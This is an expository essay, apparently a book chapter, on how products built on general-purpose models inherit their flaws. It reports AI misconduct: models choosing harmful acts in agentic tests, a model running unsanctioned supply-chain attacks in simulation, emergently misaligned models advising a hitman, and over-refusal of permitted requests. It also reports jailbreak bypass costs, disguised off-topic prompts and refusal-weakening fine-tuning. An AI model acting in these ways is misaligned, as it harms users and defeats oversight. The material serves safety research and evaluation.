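Most of a model's dispositions are undramatic. Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases, the habits of poor judgment that psychologists first described in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. An anchored model gives a higher answer when the 74 per cent question comes first. A customer who opens with "Will you refund me more than €40?" could anchor the delivery assistant in the same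 way.

To find out where such biases come from, the team fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They tested the resulting models for 32 biases and repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

Testing the raw models would not have revealed this. One of the tests measures whether a model's beliefs interfere with its logic, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both models scored about zero before fine-tuning. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent tendency, which later training brings out or modifies. If they are right, a company can inherit a disposition that it can see only after it fine-tunes the model.

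*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the arbitrary preferences of newer models by asking them to make random choices. When asked for a random popular butterfly, one version of Olmo 3 chose the monarch every time. It still chose the monarch in 93 per cent of cases when the question was put in an everyday setting, such as picking a picture for a birthday invitation. Models had such stable preferences on 9.8 per cent of the questions after pretraining and 12.6 per cent after all the later training, while preferences that depended on the wording grew from 8 to 39 per cent.

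Further fine-tuning for variety reduced the stable preferences by 4.5 percentage points and the others by 10.3. Vo and colleagues conclude that stable preferences are harder to remove. But stable preferences were less common to begin with, so the difference may be smaller in relative terms.

Safety researchers worry more about what a model does when its goals conflict than about harmless preferences, such as a liking for monarchs. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports that models given an ordinary company e-mail role sometimes chose harmful acts. This matters for premise 1 because managing e-mail doesn't require harming anyone, so the tendency probably came from the model.

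An obvious objection is that the scenarios were contrived. It helps to split the risk in two:

P(harmful act) = P(a conflict arises) × P(the model acts harmfully, given the conflict)

A contrived scenario can provide evidence about the second factor, at least for that kind of conflict, but hardly any about the first. The rate measured in such an experiment therefore doesn't predict the rate in a real product. A delivery assistant that sees one customer's order at a time will seldom meet a conflict worth acting on. If the retailer also lets it read the staff mailbox to find lost parcels, conflicts become more likely, even though its intended purpose is still deliveries and returns.

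The second factor depends on the model version. When the developer replaces the model behind the API, the retailer gets the new model's dispositions, which may be better or worse. It would be encouraging if a later model behaved well in the same scenarios, but the developer would have known about those scenarios and could have trained for them. Changing to a different model may also not remove all of the old one's traits, since some can pass to a new model through distillation.

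*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to a disloyal employee who passes every security check, and calls it an "agentic insider threat". The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. But this follows from the survey's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation, and doesn't show whether any given model fits it. The evidence that systems inherit harmful dispositions is therefore weaker than the evidence that they inherit skills or biases, though incidents with agents in 2026 make the worry hard to dismiss as hypothetical.

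### When many systems share one model

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues drew attention to what happens when many products inherit the same flaw.

Suppose 1,000 shops run delivery assistants, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten shops fail each year, and the number rarely strays far from that. If all the failures come from one flaw in one model, then in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year all 1,000 shops fail together. The average is ten a year in both cases. In general, for N systems that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of the number of failures is

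N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With 1,000 shops, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance about 100 times as large as it would be with independent failures.

Systems built on the same model can make the same mistakes, and how much this matters depends on the harm. A thousand misfiled complaints are about the same nuisance whether they happen together or over many years. Shared mistakes matter more in hiring. Suppose ten employers use filters that each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in five. If the filters err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is about one in ten million. If they run on one model and make the same mistakes, it's one in five. Each employer that tests its own filter finds a 20 per cent error rate in both cases, so testing systems one at a time can't reveal the difference.

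Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Research by Itzhak and colleagues suggests that products built on the same pretrained model will usually share its tendencies, even after different fine-tuning. Research by Steed and colleagues suggests that a company's own data can matter more than the pretrained model, in which case the products' failures would be less alike unless the companies used similar data.

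Buying models from different developers only partly protects a system from shared flaws. *DeepBias* (2026) generated test questions that expose social biases in one model that handles both images and text, then tried them on others. The questions often exposed biases in those models too, even ones from another family. Larger models did better, and two with 32 and 38 billion parameters answered 88.5 and 78.4 per cent of such questions correctly. The study covers only bias in models of this kind, so it doesn't show that a backdoor or a harmful disposition would be shared in the same way.

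An advantage of sharing a model is that the developer can repair a flaw behind the API for every shop at once, whereas 1,000 separate models would need 1,000 repairs. Whether the shared model is safer overall depends on how quickly somebody notices the flaw and how much harm it does before then.

The AI Act partly accounts for this, but only in how it treats models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes recital 110, under which systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach and can include harmful bias. A system's risk class doesn't depend on how many other systems use the same model. The retailer's assistant would be in the same class whether the retailer were the model's only customer or one of 10,000.

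## Narrowing by instructions and filters

The cheapest way to narrow a general-purpose model is to leave it unchanged and add a system prompt, a topic check on incoming messages and another check on the answers. The model keeps all its capabilities and flaws, so the system's risk depends on how often customers encounter the unwanted ones.

### Two messages to the delivery assistant

A customer writes that the tracking page shows her parcel as delivered, but she doesn't have it. The topic check, a small classifier, scores how likely a message is to concern deliveries or returns. It blocks messages that score below a threshold, and this one passes. The retailer's software joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text and sends it to the model. The model looks up the order and replies that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour. The output check, a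 second classifier, finds nothing forbidden in the reply and lets it through.

Even this exchange can go wrong. The topic check may block the customer's message because it mentions that the parcel contains kitchen knives. Or the model may make up a rule, such as that customers must report missing parcels within two days. Neither check would catch that, since the invented rule is on topic and contains nothing offensive.

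Another customer asks for a Python script to sort his holiday photos. The topic check should block the request, but it may not if he includes it in the same message as a question about a late parcel. The next layer is the system prompt. Developers train their models to give it priority over what users write, but the model's answer still depends on all the text it receives. If the model writes the script, only the output check is left, and a check that looks for harmful content will pass a harmless script. The retailer would have to check the topic of the output as well. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mentions real shopping bots that gave coding advice.

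A stricter threshold also blocks more legitimate messages. Suppose the assistant gets a million messages a year and 1 per cent of them are off topic. A topic check that catches 95 per cent of those lets 500 through. If it also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the other messages, it rejects 9,900 messages from customers with a real problem. Most shops would rather loosen such a check than turn away more customers.

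More layers help, but by less than a simple multiplication suggests. If the system prompt and the output check also miss 5 per cent each, and all three layers fail independently, only about one of the 10,000 off-topic messages gets an answer. The correct formula is

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

and the later factors will usually be larger than 5 per cent. The messages that get past the first check are the misleading ones, and whatever misled that check may mislead the next.

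### Keeping a model in its role

Yunis and colleagues tested how well a system prompt keeps a model to its task, using three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A typical prompt told the model to answer only requests about one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The researchers call such prompts "very insufficient". When one of the models was given several permitted tasks and restricted by the prompt alone, it refused 28 to 70 per cent of the requests outside those tasks, depending on the tasks and the requests. It also refused 10 to 16 per cent of the requests it should have answered.

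A probe did much better. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. The probe rejected at least 91 per cent of the unwanted requests, though in one set-up it also rejected 19 per cent of the permitted ones. A retailer that reaches its model through an API normally can't build a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

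In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested larger models with much more careful prompts. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, its permitted and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply to off-topic questions and some examples. For each assistant, they collected 50 questions within its job. They also took 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects and had another language model reword them to look like part of the job without changing what was being asked. They tested each model on more than 220,000 questions in total across English, Chinese and Hindi.

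These are the English results, in per cent, for some of the 20 open-weight and six closed models:

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
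| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

Across the 12 open models in the paper's main comparison, the average refusal rate falls from 70 per cent for plain off-topic questions to 26 per cent for disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives 70.72 per cent as the average failure rate on disguised questions. That number appears to be the drop in refusals for three of the models, which failed 83 per cent of the time.) GPT-4o mini seems strict, but it also refused a third of on-topic questions.

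Once an assistant has answered one question it should have refused, it can become more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues had each of five models, in the role of a personnel assistant, answer a disguised question and then immediately asked it another. In this role, Llama-3.3 refused 69 per cent of disguised questions when they were asked on their own, but only 3 per cent after it had answered one. The other four models' refusal rates fell by 25 to 64 percentage points. A shop that tests its assistant only with single questions would miss this.

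The team also found that adding a reminder of the system prompt after every customer message raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 per cent and barely affected its proper work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder raised refusals from 37 to 94 per cent, but acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 97 to 57 per cent. A retailer therefore has to test such a fix on its own model before relying on it.

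The off-topic questions in this benchmark are harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may also fail in more harmful ways. That doesn't necessarily follow, because developers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests. A model may help a bank customer with algebra and still refuse to help him build a bomb. The benchmark measures only how well a model keeps to its role, but on that point it supports premise 3 of the argument, that suppressed abilities can return. The rewording took no special skill, since another model did it automatically.

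The models in the table are several generations old, and the best of them already had near-perfect scores, so current frontier models may well pass this test. Lei and colleagues warn against giving such results too much weight, because they also used an unpublished attack to get versions of ChatGPT and Claude Opus to answer an off-topic coding question.

A capable model can also act outside its assigned role without any customer persuading it to. The British government's AI Security Institute ran simulations in which it told GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour, so the result concerns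 what the model attempts without them. It is a good reason not to rely on a system prompt as the only safeguard.

### Filters built to withstand attack

The best-tested filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, have a much narrower target than off-topic chat. They are meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The team listed the kinds of content to permit and to forbid, had a language model generate example conversations of both kinds, and trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's message, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway.

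Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to succeed only because a software error let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

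The prototype also refused a large number of harmless requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7 per cent. The paper's summary gives both the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points, but the first figure is for the prototype and the second is for the improved version. In automated tests, the improved version cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* repeats these figures and adds that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

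The successor uses less computation and is probably stronger. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) screen every conversation with a probe on the model's activations, much like the one Yunis and colleagues had tried. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger classifier, which reads question and answer together. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, and Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1 per cent. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. In the paper, a weakness is serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions that are at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

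The paper compares this rate, about 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, with 0.019 for the older design. The lower rate is based on only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, that many attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance alone, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

The paper has better evidence for combining different kinds of filter. The probe and the larger classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did, and together they let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The second factor in the formula for layers stays small when the second layer uses information that isn't available to the first. A topic check and an output check that both read the same words benefit less from being combined.

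These are a company's results for its own product, and they depend on who was attacking. Bounty participants again found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

Outside testers agree that safeguards have improved and that none is secure. AI Security Institute staff needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier tests, but several hours in the tests covered by the institute's December 2025 report, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. In February 2026 the institute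 presented an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

The institute's most recent published figure in hours comes from a May 2026 New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's then newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. A bored customer will spend far less time than that specialist team did, but six hours wouldn't deter a criminal group.

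A shop's protection depends heavily on whose model it uses. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known attacks on each of four leading models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search had cost more than $14,200 without finding one. FAR.AI calls its test a floor because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to newer attacks.

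Such filters come with the rented model, so the retailer doesn't have to build them, but they cover only the subjects the developer chose. A weapons classifier will let through the photo-sorting script, an invented returns policy, and advice that is fine for an adult but dangerous for a four-year-old.

### The talking bear

The Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy sold a $99 plush bear called Kumma. On its product page, FoloToy promised "both friendly chats and deep conversations to stimulate curiosity and learning" (Progressive Charlestown, 2025). The chats came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI offers to businesses of all kinds, according to Moneywise.

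In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and three other talking toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues). Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that the companies market these toys for children between 3 and 12. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* reports that Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It also gave detailed instructions for lighting a match, and in some conversations of more than ten minutes it discussed sexually explicit topics in depth (Combs, 2025). The testers concluded that the bear had very few guardrails.

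OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, and a spokesperson told NPR that the toymaker had violated OpenAI's usage policies (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its AI toys, according to an email from PIRG to its supporters, and carried out an internal safety audit. The bear was on sale again by December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks.

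The answer about matches would be harmless to most people, so there was no reason for GPT-4o to treat it as dangerous, and a weapons filter would not have blocked it. It became a hazard because FoloToy gave small children access to the model, so FoloToy needed to add a filter suited to them. The wording on the product page may carry legal weight, but it did not change the model's answers.

The case also counts against the strongest version of the argument. Within weeks of the report, the worst known answers were gone, even though the toy still ran on a general-purpose model. A downstream company can evidently fix at least the failures that others point out to it. But outside testers found these failures after the bear had gone on sale, and a fix aimed at matches and sex may leave failures on other subjects that no tester raised.

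### When little harm gets through

For the delivery assistant, one can reply that filters leak but let hardly anything harmful through. Some theorems imply that no filter can catch everything, but a shop doesn't need a perfect filter if its leaks amount to homework and photo scripts.

Judging by FAR.AI's prices, attackers seem to gain little from the assistant either, since they can break a weakly guarded model directly for less than $300. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a similar test in a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The draft rates a jailbreak mainly by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets zero points for capability, though the forum stresses that it can still be harmful. The draft covers only cyberattacks and is open for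 comment until 21 December, and the forum advises against relying on it before then.

The reply is convincing for ordinary customers and for attackers who can get the same model, or one as good, elsewhere. It would fail if the retailer's account gave access to abilities that the developer withholds from the public, because attackers would then have a reason to break the assistant. It also applies only to what the assistant writes. Once the assistant can issue refunds or read staff e-mail, a customer who persuades it to ignore its instructions may get money or private data, and the harm is no longer small.

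Kumma shows a further limit, which is that the risk left after filtering depends on who uses the product. By the forum's measure, its answer about matches would add nothing, since any adult can explain how to light one. The answer was dangerous only because the toy's users are children. FoloToy and the retailer could run the same model behind the same filters and let through the same share of bad answers, but only the retailer could call its product low-risk.

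## Narrowing by fine-tuning for one task

A retailer whose system prompt doesn't reliably limit a model to questions about parcels may try fine-tuning it on a few thousand old parcel chats instead. This will probably improve its answers to those questions, but the model will keep most of its other skills. Fine-tuning may also make it easier to get the model to do some things its developer trained it to refuse.

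### What the training changes

Each training example has three parts: a system prompt s, a customer's message u and the answer a that the retailer would have liked. The training software computes how probable the model finds that answer, adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable, and moves on to the next batch. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

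Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The sum includes only the retailer's chats. No term rewards the model for keeping its refusals or its other skills, so any change to them is a side effect.

The retailer can add to the training data examples of off-topic requests answered with a polite refusal. The model will then learn to refuse similar requests, but it may still answer ones that look different.

Many companies use a cheaper method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Anyone who has the two sets separately can drop the new one and recover the original model exactly.

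### A thin layer over old skills

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied how fine-tuning had changed the inner workings of very small models. One model had learned to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a. The team fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. Their evidence suggests the model still counted a and then added one. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it became good at counting a again. They call such a small addition to what a model already does a wrapper.

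They also tried to remove a skill by fine-tuning. They used several methods to fine-tune small language models that could write children's stories with a plot twist, so that they would write stories without one. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, 44 to 88 per cent of the models' stories had one, compared with 31 per cent for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept much of what they needed to write twists.

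These are toy models, and a higher learning rate (larger adjustments per step) changed their internal workings more. But newer work on ordinary language models supports the same picture, though there the thin layer is the developer's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can make a model's refusals collapse while only mildly reducing its general usefulness, and that a few safety examples bring the refusals back. They infer that the model still represents what makes a request dangerous, and that fine-tuning has disrupted the path from there to a refusal.

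### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues had shown this in practice three years earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama-2 model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the team counted how many got the worst score.

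One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca raised that share from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised it somewhat less. The damage varied by subject and was among the worst for malware and fraud. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse.

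Someone trying to break the refusals can do so much faster. The same team raised the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8 per cent by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents.

Those models are long obsolete, but the problem persists. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which reviews the research, the damage depends largely on which harmless examples a company chooses, and is greater when the model represents them similarly to harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound. The average effect may be modest, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 6.51 per cent rise in harmful responses that Rim and colleagues measured in 2025 after harmless fine-tuning of models with a standard architecture.

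Training on chats in which the retailer's staff cheerfully do what customers ask may also teach the assistant to do what an attacker asks. Any filters the developer runs outside the model should still work, but the model itself will refuse less often.

### Emergent misalignment

The refusal experiments concern a model that gives in to bad requests. In February 2025, a team led by Jan Betley reported a model that gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing bad. Nature later published a version of the work as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

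The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asks for ordinary code and the answer is code with a security hole and no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. But its answers on subjects unrelated to programming had also changed. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and it wrote that AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts.

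To measure the effect, the team asked each model eight open questions many times. It used GPT-4o to rate each answer for harm and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. Weaker models gave almost no misaligned answers.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code for the same tasks did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough. A model trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class. A third model, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, accepted them but did not show the broad malice of the insecure-code models, which usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues attributed the misalignment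 to the intent that the training answers imply. Giving someone insecure code without warning them looks like something a malicious assistant would do.

The rates need some caution because the eight questions were chosen from those that had produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate on the team's 48 preregistered questions was 6 per cent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the results also depend on the judge and the thresholds, and that some of the measured misalignment may be loss of ability.

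Many groups have produced the effect with other data, so it is well established. Betley and colleagues report that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. In their own experiments, they produced it by training GPT-4o on lists of numbers that GPT-4o had written when instructed to be evil. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports some misalignment even after training on harmless data expressing unpopular tastes in art. The developer can't easily prevent the effect in advance. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models, including one whose pretraining had favoured text about aligned AI, became misaligned after fine-tuning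 on each of three harmful datasets.

Writing code is as narrow a task as handling returns, but the training still changed how the model answered questions about marriage. A company that fine-tunes a model for one task therefore can't assume it only needs to test that task.

### Why a narrow task spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after the training. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into features that a person can often interpret. Several of the features that became stronger corresponded to unpleasant characters, and one of them, which they call a toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly. On this account, the model had already learned to imitate such characters from its pretraining text. The easiest way to make insecure code more probable was to strengthen the character who would write it, and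 that character also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects such as marriage.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models, as reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By artificially strengthening single features, they made up to 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and they could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken as a model becomes misaligned, and that restoring some of them can realign it.

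This fits the wrapper idea better than it first appears to, because in both cases fine-tuning builds on what the model learned in pretraining and adds little new. But a small change to the weights can have large effects if it strengthens something the model uses everywhere, although Jain's results could suggest otherwise. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which a rank-1 LoRA update was enough to have such effects.

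### The case that it is rare and repairable

Hardly any company trains its model on sabotaged code. Ordinary business data is much more like the secure code that Betley and colleagues used to train other models, which stayed well behaved. Most of the harmful datasets were also written at least partly by other language models. Wang and colleagues tried incorrect answers written by people, but Betley and colleagues report that the resulting misalignment came with a good deal of incoherence.

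Schreiber and Goldstein make the most thorough case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on the insecure code and had them complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when fine-tuned on secure code, but about taking a gun and looking for the person when fine-tuned on insecure code. Only two of the 12 open models became reliably worse than their secure-code versions, and three more did so in one of two training runs. The two reliably affected models were the largest instruction-tuned models in the study, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, so the results offer little reassurance to a retailer renting a frontier model.

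They also found that the misalignment usually came late in training, after the model had learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, they could avoid significant misalignment by stopping early and still keep at least 90 per cent of the task performance. OpenAI's customers could not stop training midway, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment in GPT-4o with almost no loss of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, after experiments on one 32-billion-parameter model.

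Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment limits their conclusion. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. This is partly unsurprising, since the test questions are about safety and harm. Stopping early also works best when the harmful content has little to do with the behaviour the company is worried about.

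More training can undo much of the damage after it has happened. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. To counter weakened refusals, Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. Adding 500 of them cut the share of worst responses from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still above the original model's 5.5 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better.

Another approach is to penalise the model during training for drifting from its original behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes this as promising. The penalty adds a term for behaviour outside the task, which the training formula otherwise lacks. But it discourages changes to any of the model's original behaviour, so it protects the model's refusals without removing the malware skills those refusals guard against.

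### Repairs that hide the damage

A company can retest its model after fine-tuning, and it should, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how a repaired model can pass. They applied several proposed remedies and then asked the usual questions in two ways, plainly and with some feature of the harmful training data added. For models trained on code, that could be a request to format the answer as a piece of Python. These are the shares of misaligned answers, in per cent:

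| Treatment of the harmful data | Model | Plain questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 10,000 good chats after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code that users had asked for | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

The bottom row corrects the original study, which had treated this kind of training as harmless, although in GPT-4o it nearly is, at 0.3 per cent. The first two rows suggest that diluting bad data may not prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had cited evidence that misalignment appears only when at least 75 per cent of the examples are insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment at 5 per cent when the question looked like code.

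They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, so that the bad behaviour seems to come from the instruction. It worked on plain questions, but an innocent system prompt, such as one telling the model to be honest, could bring the misalignment back.

Training on good chats afterwards did far better than mixing. A rate of 0.41 per cent is low, but a test of 100 such answers would miss it about two times in three.

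This pattern is less worrying for the retailer than it sounds. Suppose some of its old chats show staff misleading customers about their right to a refund. If training on those chats did cause misalignment, it would probably show up in conversations about refunds, which are the ones the retailer is most likely to test, as long as it uses realistic chats and doesn't rely on a standard safety test. The retailer is less likely to find problems that come from the developer's own training data, since it doesn't know what that data contained.

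### Premise 2 after fine-tuning

Premise 2 is that narrowing suppresses a model's capabilities, defects and dispositions without removing them. Evidence from fine-tuning on a single task supports the claim that narrowing doesn't reliably remove capabilities. Methods designed to delete a skill may do better, but training on parcels is not such a method. The evidence is more mixed for defects, because a lot of relevant data can override some of a model's biases, as happened with Steed's occupation classifiers.

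The word "suppresses" overstates what this kind of fine-tuning does. Unless the retailer includes refusals in its training data, the fine-tuning does nothing to discourage the assistant from helping with homework, photo scripts or malware. It may also weaken the developer's own suppression, in which case the assistant carries more risk than the same model with only a system prompt. Such weakening is a case of premise 3, in which a later change brings back a suppressed ability, and here the company that wanted a narrower product makes the change.

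How much risk fine-tuning adds depends on the data and on who uses the product. Weaker refusals matter little if customers only ask about parcels, but they matter a good deal if someone attacks the assistant. On present evidence, clean customer-service data seems unlikely to cause broad misalignment. However, the newest closed model that Betley's and Dubiński's teams fine-tuned was GPT-4.1, which is several generations old, and the effect has tended to be stronger in larger models. A shop that only wants its assistant to sound friendlier is probably better off changing the prompt, because this keeps the weights that the developer tested and avoids the question of whether fine-tuning has legally made the shop a provider of the model.

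## Removing a capability from the model

Researchers have developed methods meant to remove a chosen skill or body of knowledge from a model, whereas fine-tuning on parcel chats isn't meant to delete anything. Where such a method works, premise 2 of the argument is false, and a company can build on a model that no longer has the dangerous ability.

### A test for removal

A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost its knowledge of the subject or only stopped showing it. To find out which, researchers retrain the model on the subject and measure how much training restores the knowledge. Enough training will always restore it, since any capable model can learn a subject from nothing, so researchers need to compare the result with that of a model of the same design that never had the knowledge. The knowledge was gone if the first model needs as much training as the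 second, but only hidden if it needs far less.

Asking a model questions isn't enough to establish whether a capability has been removed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two models of the same design, each with 100 million parameters. One was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, the other on the English only. The researchers then trained the first model to imitate the second in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. Judging by those outputs alone, neither model knew Korean. But when the researchers retrained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

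Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If the answer is really gone, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked had the true year been 1949. Nobody can check this directly on a large model, so retraining serves as a practical substitute.

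### How unlearning works

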